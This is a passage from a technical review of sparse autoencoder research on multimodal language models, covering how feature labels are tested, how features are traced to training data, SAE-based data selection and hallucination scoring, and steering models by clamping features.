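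At layer 15 of Qwen2.5-VL-7B, the ordinary SAE scores 0.492 for images and 0.869 for text. This gap could arise because random text passages already have a high average similarity in SigLIP 2, the encoder used to compute the scores. If that average were 0.82 for random passages and 0.30 for random image regions, for example, both scores would be about 27% of the way from random to perfect. The text scores stay between 0.86 and 0.87 across all four layers, even for features with a meaning only in text, as expected if random passages score high. Scoring random regions and passages would settle the question.

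### Where labels go wrong

#### Labels from the strongest examples only

Zhang and colleagues label each feature from five of 46,684 images and compute the overlap and CLIP scores on the same five. If a feature were active on railway tracks in those five images but on ladders and piano keys in the next five hundred, these scores would not reveal it.

Testing a label only on activating examples also can't show that it is too broad. For example, "outdoor scene" would fit five pictures of railway tracks. *Evaluating Neuron Explanations* (2025) examines this weakness in image classifiers by introducing errors into the marks that show which images contain a concept, then checking whether the label's score falls. In one network's final layer, removing correct marks lowered recall (the share of activating images that the label fits) in 96% of cases, but adding incorrect marks never lowered it. Each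 change lowered the correlation between marks and activations across all images in 99% of cases.

A better test is to use the label alone to predict activations on new examples, including some where the feature is weak or inactive. Lanza and colleagues ran a similar test on text labels. They gave Llama-3.1-70B a label and randomly sampled sentences, and asked it which sentences contained the concept. The labels scored 0.78. They scored 0.80 on a second test, which asked whether highlighted words matched the label. Text SAEs on Gemma 2 9B and Llama 3.1 8B scored between 0.74 and 0.83 on the same tests, so text labels for a multimodal model can be about as good as those for text-only models. Lanza and colleagues did not run these tests on visual labels.

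The dataset affects the labels too. For the first 1,000 features, Lanza and colleagues' pipeline found 85 visual concepts with LLaVA-NeXT's images but only 57 with COCO's. Ideally, new examples used to test a label should also differ in form. *How Far Do Auto-Interpretation Labels Generalize* (2026) uses Serbian, which is written in both Cyrillic and Latin letters, to test whether text labels still hold when only the script changes. For images, a similar test could compare a photograph with a drawing of the same scene.

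#### Large regions raise the average

Averaging a feature's activation over all 576 patches can rank images where it is weakly active over a large area above images where it is strongly active on a few patches. Suppose a feature has an activation of 10 on six patches showing a whistle in one picture, and 1 on 120 patches of grass in another. The averages are 0.10 and 0.21, so the grass picture ranks higher, and the feature may be labelled "grass" although it is ten times as active on the whistle. Ranking images by their most active patch and labelling the feature again would reveal this kind of error.

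The S²AE pipeline selects images for labelling a feature by multiplying the feature's average activation by the overlap between the active region and the best-matching group of patches. In the study's example, one feature is active on rice, on rice together with part of a table, and most strongly on a shelf of a similar colour. The overlap factor favours the image where the feature is active only on rice. This makes the label tidier but hides evidence that the feature responds to more than rice. Researchers could use the selected images to write the label and an unfiltered set to test it.

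#### Object, breed or action

The right test pictures can resolve the ambiguity in Kravets and colleagues' example of a dog feature. If a feature's strongest images all show running pugs, more of the same would not settle its label, but three other pictures would:

| Test picture | Prediction from "dog" | Prediction from "pug" | Prediction from "running" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sleeping pug | Active | Active | Inactive |
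| Running beagle | Active | Inactive | Active |
| Running horse | Inactive | Inactive | Active |

One of Zhang and colleagues' features is active on pictures of eating and on the written word "hungry", and increasing its activation made the model tell a story about greed. "Eating", "hunger" and "greed" each describe part of this behaviour, so the feature's label is ambiguous. The S²AE pipeline can hide differences between labels like these, because its instructions count "dog species" and "dog" as a perfect match.

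*Sparse CLIP* labels features without a labelling model. It runs a vocabulary of 98,619 words through a joint embedding model and names each feature after the words that activate it most. This method could distinguish "pug" from "dog" if the two words activate the feature to different degrees. But it works only if the same feature is active on both words and images. If a concept is split between one feature for images and another for words, the words that most activate the image feature may be unrelated to its images.

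#### Labelling models that make the same mistakes

LLaVA-OneVision-72B labels features of LLaVA-NeXT-8B, and Qwen3-VL-8B helps to label those of Qwen2.5-VL-7B. Models from the same family may make the same mistakes about images. If both models mistake Pomeranians for foxes, a feature that responds to Pomeranians may get the label "fox" and still look coherent. Qwen3-VL-8B also writes the captions in the S²AE study, so the same mistake could appear in both the image label and the text label and count as agreement.

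CLIP scores carry a similar risk, because LLaVA-NeXT processes images with CLIP's encoder. Lanza and colleagues therefore repeated their matching test with ALIGN, another joint embedding model. The right label came first in 13% of cases with Zhang and colleagues' method and 47% with Lanza and colleagues' method. These results are close to those with CLIP, so a quirk of CLIP is unlikely to explain the difference between the methods. Researchers could test for errors shared with the labelling model by using a labelling model from another family, or by having people label the same examples without seeing the model's answer.

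An accurate label may be weak evidence of what the model has learned, because some features could get sensible labels even in an untrained network. Patches of blue sky, for example, may have similar activations even when the weights are random. A useful control is to train an SAE on the same network with random weights and run the same labelling pipeline. In LLaVA, researchers could randomise only the language model and keep the trained image encoder and projector. If the labels scored just as well, the image encoder had probably already separated the concepts, and the labels would be poor evidence that the language model had learned to represent them.

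## How are features traced to data, and what is that link good for?

Researchers can find which examples activate a feature by running data through the model, but this doesn't show which training data caused the model to learn the feature. The methods described here for multimodal language models find only the activating examples. Researchers use these examples mainly to choose training data and to check whether a response fits an image.

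### Activating data and causing data

A photograph taken yesterday can activate a zebra feature in a model trained last year, so data can activate a feature without having been used in training. A training example can also help a feature form without activating it much. For example, pictures of horses may help a model learn to recognise zebras.

Chen, Luo and Pan (2026), in *Mechanistic Data Attribution*, looked for causing data in Pythia, a family of small text-only models. They studied induction heads, which are attention heads that continue a pattern from earlier in the text. They estimated each training sample's influence on a head as

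influence(z) = −∇L(z)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇f

where L(z) is the training loss on sample z and f measures how well the head works. Both gradients cover only the head's own parameters. H is the Hessian, a matrix that describes how the loss curves, and they approximated it because computing the exact inverse costs too much. The result estimates how much f would change if the sample counted slightly more in training.

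Suppose there is a single parameter, with ∇L(z) = −2, H = 4 and ∇f = 3. The influence is then −(−2 × 3)/4 = 1.5. Training on the sample increases the parameter, which improves the head.

Because this is only an estimate, Chen, Luo and Pan tested it by retraining the models. Removing the most influential samples, at most 10% of the data, delayed or suppressed the heads, and duplicating those samples made the heads form sooner. Removing or duplicating random samples had little effect. Many of the most influential samples were highly repetitive, such as XML, LaTeX or meaningless strings of characters.

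However, the heads eventually reached similar scores whether the influential samples had been removed or duplicated. They also kept developing when 95% of the samples in a critical period were masked at random. So learning some features may not depend on any small set of examples, although certain examples can make those features appear sooner.

Repeating this for a zebra feature in LLaVA would be harder because the feature could come from the language model's original training text, CLIP's captioned images or the later training on visual instructions. Model diffing can show which features changed during multimodal training, but not which examples changed them. Researchers would have to estimate how much each example influenced the feature at each stage, then retrain without the most influential ones. For comparison, they could retrain without the same number of examples that strongly activate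 the feature but have little estimated influence on it. If this had the same effect on the feature, researchers could reasonably use the examples that activate a feature as a substitute for those that cause it.

The SAE also has its own training data. *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) reports that individual features become much more reproducible when the SAE trains on more activations. If a zebra feature disappeared after researchers retrained the model and fitted a new SAE, the new SAE might be the reason.

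Chen, Luo and Pan include only preliminary experiments on SAE features. *Symbolic Mechanistic Data Attribution* (2026) extends their approach by tracing training data to a learned policy that describes the model's behaviour in terms of SAE features. This could help when a behaviour doesn't depend on a single known feature.

### How SAE-V ranks training examples

Lou and colleagues use activating data to decide which examples to train a multimodal model on. Their method, SAE-V, has four steps:

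1. They run 1,000 examples from the dataset through the model and the SAE. For each feature, they collect the text and visual tokens on which its activation is above 1.
2. They give each feature its cross-modal weight, using its top five text tokens and top five visual tokens.
3. They score every example in the dataset by adding up the weights of all the features that are active anywhere in it.
4. They sort the examples by score and keep those at the top.

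Here is how the method would rank three invented examples:

| Training example | Weights of active features | Number active | Sum | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zebra, with a short and accurate answer | 0.9, 0.8 | 2 | 1.7 | 0.85 |
| Crowded market, with a long and vague answer | Eight features at 0.3 | 8 | 2.4 | 0.30 |
| Blurred screenshot, with an unrelated answer | 0.4, 0.2, 0.1 | 3 | 0.7 | 0.23 |

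SAE-V ranks the market first because it sums the feature weights, even though each of the market's features has a low weight. Ranking by the average would put the zebra first. A sum favours examples that activate many features, which probably include crowded pictures and long answers. If all features had about the same weight, the ranking would mostly reflect how many features each example activates.

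Lou and colleagues tested the number of active features as a separate filter, and it also generally did better than random selection. Some of SAE-V's benefit may therefore come from this number rather than the features' weights. Lou and colleagues also tested a co-occurrence filter, which counts only features active in both modalities of the same example.

All three filters score each example separately, so a thousand nearly identical market pictures could all rank near the top. Two later methods account for what they have already selected. *Hierarchical Data Selection via Manifold Coverage and Sparse Feature Coverage* (Sun, Yang and colleagues, 2026) averages the contributions of an example's active features instead of adding them up, and divides each feature's contribution by one plus the number of selected examples that already activate it. A feature active in nine selected examples therefore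 counts for a tenth as much as a new one.

Zhang, Hulkund and colleagues (2026), in *Mind the Tail*, choose a set of images that maximises

Σ log(1 + total activation of feature c in the set)

where the sum runs over all features. The first unit of activation for a feature adds log 2, or about 0.69, while the tenth adds only log(11/10), or about 0.10. This steers the selection towards rare concepts. To avoid picking isolated oddities, they also give an image credit for features that are active in similar images.

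### Does SAE-V select better training data?

In the ImageNet test described earlier, the patches that Lou and colleagues chose with SAE-V gave much higher accuracy than random ones, but choosing patches by a simple count of active features worked about as well.

Lou and colleagues' main test was preference tuning. They took 40,000 examples from Align-Anything, a dataset that includes preferred and rejected answers to questions about images, and selected part of them. They trained LLaVA-NeXT-7B on the selected examples with Direct Preference Optimization (DPO), which makes the preferred answer more likely relative to the rejected one. They repeated the experiment with Chameleon-7B, first on Align-Anything and then on RLAIF-V, another preference dataset.

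The table shows the LLaVA-Bench results they highlight. The last column is each score divided by the reported ratio, which gives the score with all the data.

| Model and dataset | Filter | Data kept | Score | Relative to all data | Implied score with all data |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-NeXT-7B, Align-Anything | SAE-V | 20% | 104.20 | 108% | 96.5 |
| LLaVA-NeXT-7B, Align-Anything | Co-occurrence | 50% | 108.17 | 115% | 94.1 |
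| Chameleon-7B, Align-Anything | SAE-V | 70% | 52.13 | 120% | 43.4 |
| Chameleon-7B, RLAIF-V | SAE-V | 10% | 54.23 | 125% | 43.4 |

The two LLaVA rows should imply the same score, because the model and the full dataset are the same. They don't, and rounding can't explain the difference. Both subsets still beat the full data, the 20% subset by 8% or 11% and the 50% subset by 12% or 15%, depending on which figure is right.

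The two Chameleon rows have the opposite problem, since they use different datasets but imply the same full-data score. This may be a coincidence, or the RLAIF-V result may use the score for the full Align-Anything data as its baseline. In the second case, the 125% would not show that a tenth of RLAIF-V is better than all of it.

The share of the data kept for the best score ranges from 10% to 70%. Lou and colleagues compared many shares on LLaVA-Bench and reported the best scores on the same benchmark, so someone choosing a share in advance would probably gain less. SAE-V beat random selection at every share tested on LLaVA-NeXT, which is stronger evidence than the best scores. On Chameleon with Align-Anything, the filters differed little from random selection when they kept a small share of the data, and differed most when they kept 50% to 70%.

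#### The reliance on LLaVA-Bench

All of these scores come from a small benchmark with an AI judge. Liu and colleagues' LLaVA-Bench has a 90-question version and a 60-question version. A language model rates each answer and a reference answer, and the score is the answer's rating as a percentage of the reference's, so it can exceed 100. If the judge gives higher ratings to a certain style, a filter that selects examples in that style could raise the score without improving the model's vision. SAE-V may tend to select examples with long answers, so a useful control would be to select the same number of examples by length alone.

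Lou and colleagues also computed the average cross-modal weight of the features in each tuned LLaVA model. This average had a correlation of 0.84 with the LLaVA-Bench score, which corresponds to about 71% of the variation in scores. But the models are all versions of LLaVA-NeXT-7B tuned on overlapping parts of one dataset, and some other effect of the tuning could have raised both the weights and the scores. A correlation across models that different groups had trained independently would be more informative.

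Lou and colleagues also compared SAE-V with IFD, a filter that rates an example by how much the instruction helps a model predict the answer. The two did about equally well, though IFD had a slightly higher peak. They see an advantage in SAE-V because it needs no additional model, whereas IFD requires one trained for the purpose. However, SAE-V does need an SAE, and the one for LLaVA-NeXT has about 540 million parameters in its encoder and decoder matrices, so the advantage applies mainly to people who already have a suitable SAE.

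#### Gains from other selection methods

Broader tests suggest smaller gains. Sun and colleagues selected data for supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns to reproduce given answers. They trained their SAE on vectors from a separate embedding model that represents an image, question and answer together. They also grouped similar examples, selected from each group, and added quality ratings from another multimodal model.

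When trained on 10% of the Vision-Flan dataset, selected using an SAE, LLaVA-1.5-7B reached 102.1% of its full-data performance, compared with 95.3% for a random 10%. With 15%, it reached 103.2%. These figures average 12 benchmarks and three training runs, so they are less likely to reflect one judge's quirks. SAE-based selection without the grouping step reached 101.4%, which suggests that the SAE contributes most of the improvement over random selection. On LLaVA-CoT, a visual reasoning dataset, 15% of the data gave 102.8%. EL2N, an older method that doesn't use an SAE, came close with 102.5%.

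A selected subset is less likely to beat the full dataset when a model is trained from scratch. Zhang, Hulkund and colleagues trained CLIP on parts of a dataset of about 12 million captioned images. Zero-shot accuracy on ImageNet was 32.4% with the full dataset, 25.9% with the half they selected and 20.9% with a random half. Preference tuning comes after a model has learned most of what it knows, so the model loses less when examples are left out, and bad examples may make it worse.

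### Checking a response against its image

*Reducing Hallucinations in Multimodal LLMs with Modality-Aware Sparse Autoencoders* uses features to decide which of two responses a model should learn to prefer. The aim is to reduce hallucinations, meaning descriptions of things that aren't in the picture. The method takes the features in MA-SAE's shared bank and computes

grounding score = features active in both the image and the response / features active in the response

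A feature counts as active if it is active on at least one token. If a response activates eight shared features and the image also activates six of them, the score is 6/8, or 0.75. The response with the higher score is used as the preferred one for DPO. Features for phrases such as "appears to be" should be in the text bank, where they don't affect the score.

#### AI judges and hedging

Developers often have an AI model judge which response is better. The MA-SAE study tested whether such judges respond to style. It took 96 responses that LLaVA-1.5-7B gave on MMHal-Bench, a hallucination benchmark, and edited them by fixed rules. The rules changed phrases such as "there is" to "there appears to be", added an opening about the visual information in the image, and put a filler sentence at the end. The edits added no objects or other details.

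| Judge | Original score | Score after edits | Flagged as hallucinated, original | Flagged after edits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 2.38 | 2.58 | 56.3% | 53.1% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 2.19 | 2.35 | 62.5% | 61.5% |
| GPT-5.5 | 2.13 | 2.29 | 63.5% | 60.4% |

All three judges gave significantly higher scores to the edited responses. The changes in the last two columns amount to only one to three responses out of 96. The experiment can't separate the effect of hedging from that of the opening or the extra length, because all the edits were made together. A hedge also weakens a claim slightly, so a judge might reasonably treat "there appears to be a bottle" as a smaller mistake than "there is a bottle".

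The same tendency appears in training data. VLFeedback is a dataset of responses from 12 multimodal models, rated by GPT-4V. Among pairs of similar length, the preferred responses contained 1.48 times as many hedging phrases as the rejected ones. After DPO on these preferences, LLaVA-1.5-7B used 2.3 times as many hedges as before. With MA-SAE's labels, the ratio between preferred and rejected responses was only 1.02.

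#### Effects on hallucination

The MA-SAE study then trained models on the same candidate responses with labels from five methods: GPT-4V, MA-SAE, the similarity between CLIP's vectors for the image and response, DA-DPO (which combines CLIP similarity with a multimodal model's probabilities), and a score based on SAE-V's weights. The table gives the results for LLaVA-1.5-7B. The first three columns show the percentage of responses with a hallucination on each benchmark, and the last shows the percentage of objects in AMBER's pictures that the responses mention.

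| Source of labels | AMBER | Object HalBench | COCO | Objects mentioned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No tuning | 35.6 | 52.7 | 60.8 | 51.8 |
| GPT-4V | 32.7 | 43.7 | 52.0 | 54.3 |
| CLIP similarity | 30.4 | 42.3 | 50.6 | 55.3 |
| DA-DPO | 31.9 | 51.3 | 56.0 | 53.5 |
| SAE-V | 39.5 | 59.3 | 65.8 | 54.1 |
| MA-SAE | 17.2 | 18.7 | 29.0 | 48.0 |

MA-SAE's labels reduced hallucinations far more than the others. On InternVL3-8B, the improvement was smaller. The hallucination rate on Object HalBench fell from 27.0% without tuning to 21.0% with MA-SAE's labels, but rose to 30.3% with GPT-4V's. Tuning LLaVA-1.5-7B on SAE-V's labels made it hallucinate more. However, this doesn't test Lou and colleagues' filter, because they designed SAE-V to select preference pairs, not to decide which response in a pair is better.

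Some of MA-SAE's gain on LLaVA comes from less detailed responses. The grounding score measures how much of the response the image supports, not how much of the image the response describes. If a longer response activates 20 shared features and the image activates 14 of them, the response scores 0.70 and ranks below a shorter one that scores 0.75, although it may describe more of the image correctly. In VLFeedback, MA-SAE ranked the shorter response higher in 76% of pairs, and the tuned LLaVA model mentioned fewer objects.

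The MA-SAE study includes several checks on this problem. One compared the models trained with GPT-4V's and MA-SAE's labels on 442 AMBER pictures where both mentioned exactly the same real objects. Their hallucination rates were 31.7% and 15.8%, respectively. In another experiment, LLaVA generated its own candidate responses, which were closer in length. The model trained with MA-SAE's labels then mentioned about as many objects as the one trained with an AI judge's labels, but its hallucination rate was lower, at 23.8% versus 28.7% on AMBER and 23.0% versus 42.3% on Object HalBench. The smaller gap on AMBER suggests that length explains part of the original result there, but the gap on Object HalBench remained large.

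The separate vision and text banks also seem to help. In the experiment with LLaVA's own responses, removing them raised the hallucination rate on Object HalBench from 23.0% to 42.3%, the same rate as with the AI judge.

The clearest evidence that the score detects missing objects comes from a test on more than 2,000 correct captions. Each was paired with a false caption of the same length and style, in which one object was replaced with another that was not in the picture. With LLaVA-1.5-7B's features, the grounding score identified the correct caption in 94.3% of pairs, compared with 81.6% for an AI judge. When the replacement was something likely to appear in such a scene, such as a knife instead of a fork, the grounding score was right in 88.4% of pairs and the judge in 79.3%.

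### How a wrong response can score well

A response can name the right objects but get their number or position wrong. Suppose a picture shows two dogs to the left of a horse, and a response describes "three dogs to the right of a horse". If numbers and positions activate only features in the text bank, this response gets the same score as a correct description, and the method chooses between tied responses at random. Even if the shared bank has a feature for "right of", the image may activate it too, because the horse is to the right of the dogs.

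The score compares two sets of features without recording which features belong to which object, so "a red car and a blue bus" could count as support for "a blue car and a red bus". Negation could also reverse the result. If the picture shows a horse, the false statement "there is no horse" may look well grounded because it can activate the same horse feature as the picture. The true statement "there is no bicycle" may lose points because the picture doesn't activate the bicycle feature.

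Context could help with some of these errors. The MA-SAE study points out that its features come from hidden states, which depend on the whole sentence, not just single words. "A man feeding a horse" and "a horse feeding a man" might therefore activate different features. But the hidden states of response tokens can also carry information from the image. A word may activate a dog feature because the model has processed a picture of a dog, even if the response never mentions one. This would raise the score without making the response more accurate.

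Weak or mistaken visual activations can count as support too. LLaVA-1.5-7B has 576 visual tokens per image, and each can activate up to 37 shared features, so an image can produce up to 21,312 activations across only 8,192 features. One stray activation in the background is enough to support a word. If the model mistakes a remote control for a phone, its visual tokens may activate a phone feature, and a response that mentions a phone will appear correct. Scoring the response with features from a different model could reveal some of these errors.

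The results don't show how common most of these failures are, because the evaluations focus on whether objects are present. Researchers could adapt the caption test by changing "two" to "three", "left" to "right" or "red" to "blue" without changing the objects. If the grounding score were higher for the correct caption only about half the time, the score would be useful for detecting invented objects but not other mistakes.

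## Do the features drive the model's answers, and would simpler methods do as well?

Changing a feature sometimes changes a multimodal language model's answer in the way one would expect from the feature's label, but even an accurately labelled feature may not have this effect. When Zhang and colleagues raised the activations of 100 object features in LLaVA-NeXT-8B, only 11 changed the model's output. It is also unclear whether SAEs are better than simpler methods for changing answers, because most direct comparisons have used only text.

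### Why an accurately labelled feature may have no effect

Later layers use only part of the information in an activation, and which part depends on the question. Suppose an activation x is 5 times a "dog" direction (0.6, 0.8, 0) plus 2 times a "snow" direction (0, 0, 1), and the rest of the model chooses between "yes" and "no" according to the dot product r·x, where r depends on the question. A feature with activation z and decoder direction d adds z(r·d) to this dot product. If r is (1, 0, 0) for the question "Is there an animal?", the dog feature contributes 3 and the snow feature contributes nothing. The snow feature is active and its label is right, but removing it would leave the answer unchanged. For "Is it winter?", r might be (0, 0, 1), and only the snow feature would contribute.

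A feature on a visual token can also appear in too late a layer to have much effect on the answer. Rajaram and colleagues' experiments suggest that LLaVA-NeXT has already copied much of the relevant information to the text tokens by the middle layers.

### Setting a feature to a chosen value

The most direct test is to change a feature and run the rest of the model. In slightly simplified notation, Zhang and colleagues compute

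z = ReLU(E(x − b) + c)

zⱼ = s on the chosen tokens

x̂ = D·TopK(z) + b

where j is the feature and s is the value they give it. The next layer then receives x̂ instead of x. Setting s to zero tests whether the model was relying on the feature. Setting it to a high value tests whether the feature can change the answer, which is a different matter. If a feature never exceeds 8 on real pictures, for example, its effect at 50 may reveal little about its normal role.

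This procedure also replaces the original activation with the SAE's imperfect reconstruction, so a change in the answer could come from the reconstruction error. The right comparison is therefore with the unsteered reconstruction rather than the untouched model. Kravets and colleagues avoid the problem by adding a multiple of the decoder direction to the original activation, which is otherwise unchanged.

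### Estimating each feature's effect with a gradient

To find the features behind a particular answer, Zhang and colleagues look at logits, the raw scores that a model gives to each possible next token. For an answer c and an alternative b, such as "yes" and "no", they define the gap

g = logit(c) − logit(b)

The influence of feature j on token i is the change in the gap when they set that feature to zero on that token:

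Iᵢⱼ = g(after) − g(before)

A negative value means that the feature supported the model's answer. With 576 visual tokens and 256 active features on each, measuring this exactly would take 147,456 runs of the model for one question about one picture. They therefore use a linear approximation, which needs only one forward and one backward pass:

Iᵢⱼ ≈ −zᵢⱼ × ∂g/∂zᵢⱼ

If the gap is 3 and a feature with an activation of 4 has a gradient of 0.5, its estimated influence is −2, so removing it should shrink the gap to 1.

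The estimate can be badly wrong when an effect levels off. Suppose a feature raises the gap by 1 for each unit of activation up to 2 and has no further effect. At an activation of 5 the gradient is zero, so the estimated effect is zero, although removing the feature would lower the gap by 2. Redundancy causes errors in both the estimate and exact removal. If a "dog" feature and a "fur" feature are each enough to produce the answer "yes", removing either one doesn't change the answer, and only removing both would show that the model uses them.

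### Case studies on emotion and hallucination

Zhang and colleagues studied emotion in LLaVA-NeXT-8B by setting features to fixed values, which they call clamping. They gave the model a picture of a joyful scene and asked about its feelings. Its first answer was that it did not experience emotions, but after they clamped a "happy" feature to a high value, its answer expressed happiness. Clamping a "sad" feature had a similar effect when they asked, "What is your feeling right now?"

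To find such features, the researchers took a picture that showed the emotion and listed the 30 to 100 most active features. They skipped some at the top of the list, which mostly represented colours and shapes; the "happy" feature ranked only 78th on its picture. They then chose features by hand, based on each feature's activating examples and the effect of clamping it. These cases show that a feature found through pictures can change what the model writes about emotions, but they can't show how often clamping works, because the researchers had already seen its effect when they chose the features. They also aren't evidence that the model has emotions, since any direction that makes the word "happy" more likely could produce the same reply.

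Other examples show that labels based on images can be poor guides to a feature's effect on text. Clamping a feature for pictures of chairs led to a story about a chairman, and clamping one for keys led to a story about developing analytic software.

The test of 100 object features better shows how often clamping works. Zhang and colleagues showed the model a plain white picture and asked what it saw. Clamping had an effect for 11 of the features. GPT-4o rated the relevance of selected steered answers at 6.36 out of 10 on average, compared with 2.02 for a random selection, so the effects were fairly specific where they occurred. The other 89 features may still matter in other contexts, because a white picture gives the model nothing to combine them with.

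The hallucination study used a map from HallusionBench, a benchmark of questions that can lead models to ignore the image. LLaVA answered "yes" to a question about Bolivia and the Amazon Basin, although the map did not show Bolivia. Zhang and colleagues used the gradient method to find the ten features that contributed most to the model answering "yes" rather than "no". In the image, these features were active mostly on the legend and the country names. In the question, the word "Bolivia" contributed most. They concluded that the model had found the relevant parts of the map, but that its answer was influenced by the question and by what it had learned in training.

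They then guessed that features for reading text in pictures would make the model rely more on the map. Clamping a feature for the word "Barcelona" on street signs made the model reply that the map did not provide enough information, and clamping a feature for "Los" on traffic signs also removed the false claim. However, they chose these features for what they represent, not for their attribution scores, so the result doesn't confirm the attribution. Setting the ten features that favoured "yes" to zero would have been a more direct test. The experiment also lacks controls that clamp unrelated features to the same value or ask about maps that do show Bolivia. An intervention that only made the model more hesitant would correct this mistake but spoil right answers elsewhere.

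Zhang and colleagues clamped a single feature to a high value in a test on 100 examples from the benchmark. The answer improved in 9 cases, got worse in 2 and stayed the same in 89. If clamping were equally likely to help or harm, a split at least this uneven among the 11 changed answers would occur about 7% of the time. They describe the features they clamped as irrelevant to the questions, so any real benefit might come from disturbing the model rather than from a particular concept.

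### Steering LLaVA through its image encoder

In *Sparse Autoencoders Learn Monosemantic Features in Vision-Language Models*, Pach and colleagues trained an SAE with 65,536 features on patch vectors from layer 22 of CLIP's image encoder. They inserted it into LLaVA-1.5-7B between the encoder and the projector, so that they could intervene before the image reached the language model. To steer the model, they set one feature to the same value on every patch. They did not change the text or the language model's weights.

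They gave LLaVA a white picture and the instruction "Write me a short love poem", then gradually raised the value of a pencil feature. The poem first mentioned white, then included attributes of pencils, and finally was only about pencils. They also set features to negative values to suppress objects. With a photograph of knives and strawberries on a cutting board, lowering the knife feature made LLaVA first describe the knives as wooden utensils and then omit them, while it still described the board and the strawberries.

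For a broader test, Pach and colleagues set one feature to 100 and asked LLaVA to name in exactly one word what was in the picture. They used CLIP to measure how similar the word was to the 16 images that most strongly activated the feature.

| Test | Without steering | With steering |
|---|---|---|
| White picture, 1,000 features | 0.212 | 0.259 |
| 1,000 ImageNet pictures, 10 features | 0.211 | 0.263 |

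With the white picture, steering raised the average answer's score from about 28% to 76% of the way between the score for a random class name (0.185) and the score for the correct one (0.283). This is better evidence than a few striking poems, because Pach and colleagues used the first 1,000 features instead of choosing the ones that worked. Comparing each word with other features' images would be a useful further control. If any strong intervention made LLaVA name a common object, some of the increase might not depend on the feature.

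The effect seems much more reliable than in Zhang and colleagues' test, possibly because the whole language model still has to process the altered picture. This explanation is tentative because the two studies also use different models, SAEs and measures. The experiment shows that LLaVA responds to these directions at extreme values, but it doesn't show that LLaVA normally depends on them. In ordinary use, this SAE's features never have negative activations.

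### Removing and replacing objects with VISTA

Kravets and colleagues measured steering more systematically in their VISTA models, whose projectors they had trained to produce visual tokens that a text SAE can reconstruct. They took 100 COCO photographs in which the target object covered 2% to 30% of the picture, and used COCO's bounding boxes to find its patches. They subtracted 10 times the decoder direction of the object's text feature from those patches to remove the object, or added 10 times another object's direction to replace it. They did this in the first three layers of the Gemma models and the first two of LLaMA.

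A language model then scored each new description:

- 0 if removal left the object in the description, or if replacement failed to introduce the new object or left the old one in place;
- 1 if the change succeeded but the description also contained new details that were not in the picture;
- 2 if the change succeeded without such inventions.

The table shows how many pictures received each score, and the average score, with Gemma-2-2B as the language model. The rows marked "image SAE" use features from CLIP's encoder, either with Pach and colleagues' method or with PatchSAE, an SAE trained on individual patches. Kravets and colleagues adapted PatchSAE for steering.

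| Method | Image encoder | Removal: scores of 2 / 1 / 0 | Average | Replacement: scores of 2 / 1 / 0 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VISTA | DINOv2 | 47 / 49 / 4 | 1.43 | 59 / 28 / 13 | 1.46 |
| VISTA | I-JEPA | 8 / 25 / 67 | 0.41 | 17 / 47 / 36 | 0.81 |
| VISTA | CLIP | 18 / 4 / 78 | 0.40 | 7 / 4 / 89 | 0.18 |
| Image SAE, Pach and colleagues, all patches | CLIP | 11 / 84 / 5 | 1.06 | 8 / 49 / 43 | 0.65 |
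| Image SAE, Pach and colleagues, object's patches | CLIP | 24 / 23 / 53 | 0.71 | 23 / 14 / 63 | 0.60 |
| Image SAE, PatchSAE, object's patches | CLIP | 5 / 55 / 40 | 0.65 | 34 / 31 / 35 | 0.99 |
| Projector trained without the SAE loss | DINOv2 | 10 / 2 / 88 | 0.22 | 3 / 0 / 97 | 0.06 |
| Projector trained without the SAE loss | CLIP | 13 / 20 / 67 | 0.46 | 16 / 6 / 78 | 0.38 |

VISTA with DINOv2 scored 35% higher than the best image SAE on removal and 47% higher on replacement. But the image SAEs all used CLIP, and VISTA with CLIP did worse than all of them. The gains therefore depend on combining VISTA with DINOv2, and don't show that text features are better for steering than image features. An SAE trained on DINOv2's patches would make a fairer comparison.

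The average score also overrates crude interventions. With Pach and colleagues' method, 84 of 100 removals fell into the middle category, where the object was gone but the model had invented something else. Scrambling the patches might produce the same result. VISTA looks even better when only scores of 2 are counted, with 47 clean removals against 24 for the best image SAE, and 59 clean replacements against 34.

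With DINOv2, steering mostly stopped working when Kravets and colleagues trained the projector without the SAE loss. The same happened with larger language models: Gemma-2-9B scored 1.46 and 1.49 with the loss but 0.22 and 0.04 without it, and LLaMA-3.1-8B scored 1.29 and 1.56 with it but 0.00 and 0.02 without it. This is good evidence that the loss made visual tokens respond to text directions. Models trained without the loss might still respond to directions derived from images, which worked for Rajaram and colleagues in LLaVA-NeXT. The two projectors may also produce visual token vectors of different lengths, in which case adding 10 times a direction would change one model's tokens proportionally more than the other's.

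Kravets and colleagues used one picture to test whether the intervention merely made the word "dog" more likely. When they subtracted the cat direction and added the dog direction in the image patches showing the cat, the model described a dog on a couch with a pillow, which matched the rest of the scene. When they made the same change to the text tokens instead, the model described a dog playing in the grass with a cat. So the location of the change mattered, at least in this example.

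#### Why removing a cat can produce a person

Removing the cat from that picture made the model describe a person in a white shirt and a red scarf on the couch. Removing a bird from a branch in another picture made it describe a fish hanging from the branch. Kravets and colleagues explain that subtraction does not fill in the background. The altered patches still contain something, which the language model has to fit into a coherent description.

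For example, if a patch contains 4 units of "cat" and 3 of "sitting on a couch", subtracting 10 units of "cat" leaves −6 units of "cat" and doesn't change the 3 of "sitting on a couch". The activation still indicates that something is sitting there, and a person is a likely candidate. It contains no information about the cushion behind the cat, because the camera never recorded it. The −6 is also a problem, because no real picture would produce it.

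Replacement gives the model something definite to describe, which may be why it produced more scores of 2 than removal did in all three language models with DINOv2. If the model invents a person after removal, that is therefore weak evidence about what the cat feature represents. Copying in the activation of a nearby patch of empty couch might be a better way to test removal.

VISTA changes the projector, so its results don't show which features an ordinary model uses. Batra and colleagues, who removed spatial features, provide stronger evidence about ordinary models.

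### Would neurons do as well?

SAEs are meant to separate unrelated concepts that share a neuron, but Cammarata argues that researchers misread the evidence for such mixing. In a well-known example from the image classifier InceptionV1, a car feature appeared to spread into several dog neurons. Researchers took this as a sign that the network was storing the car feature in a combination of neurons for later use, but Cammarata reports that no later neuron uses that combination.

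Almost none of the neurons in InceptionV1's last layer were easy to interpret. Cammarata changed the architecture in ways that help deep layers learn, without changing the model's size or training data, and found that 99% to 100% of the last layer's neurons became interpretable. Across a 300-fold range of sizes, neurons in smaller versions stood for broader concepts, such as cars in general rather than particular kinds of car, and did not combine unrelated things.

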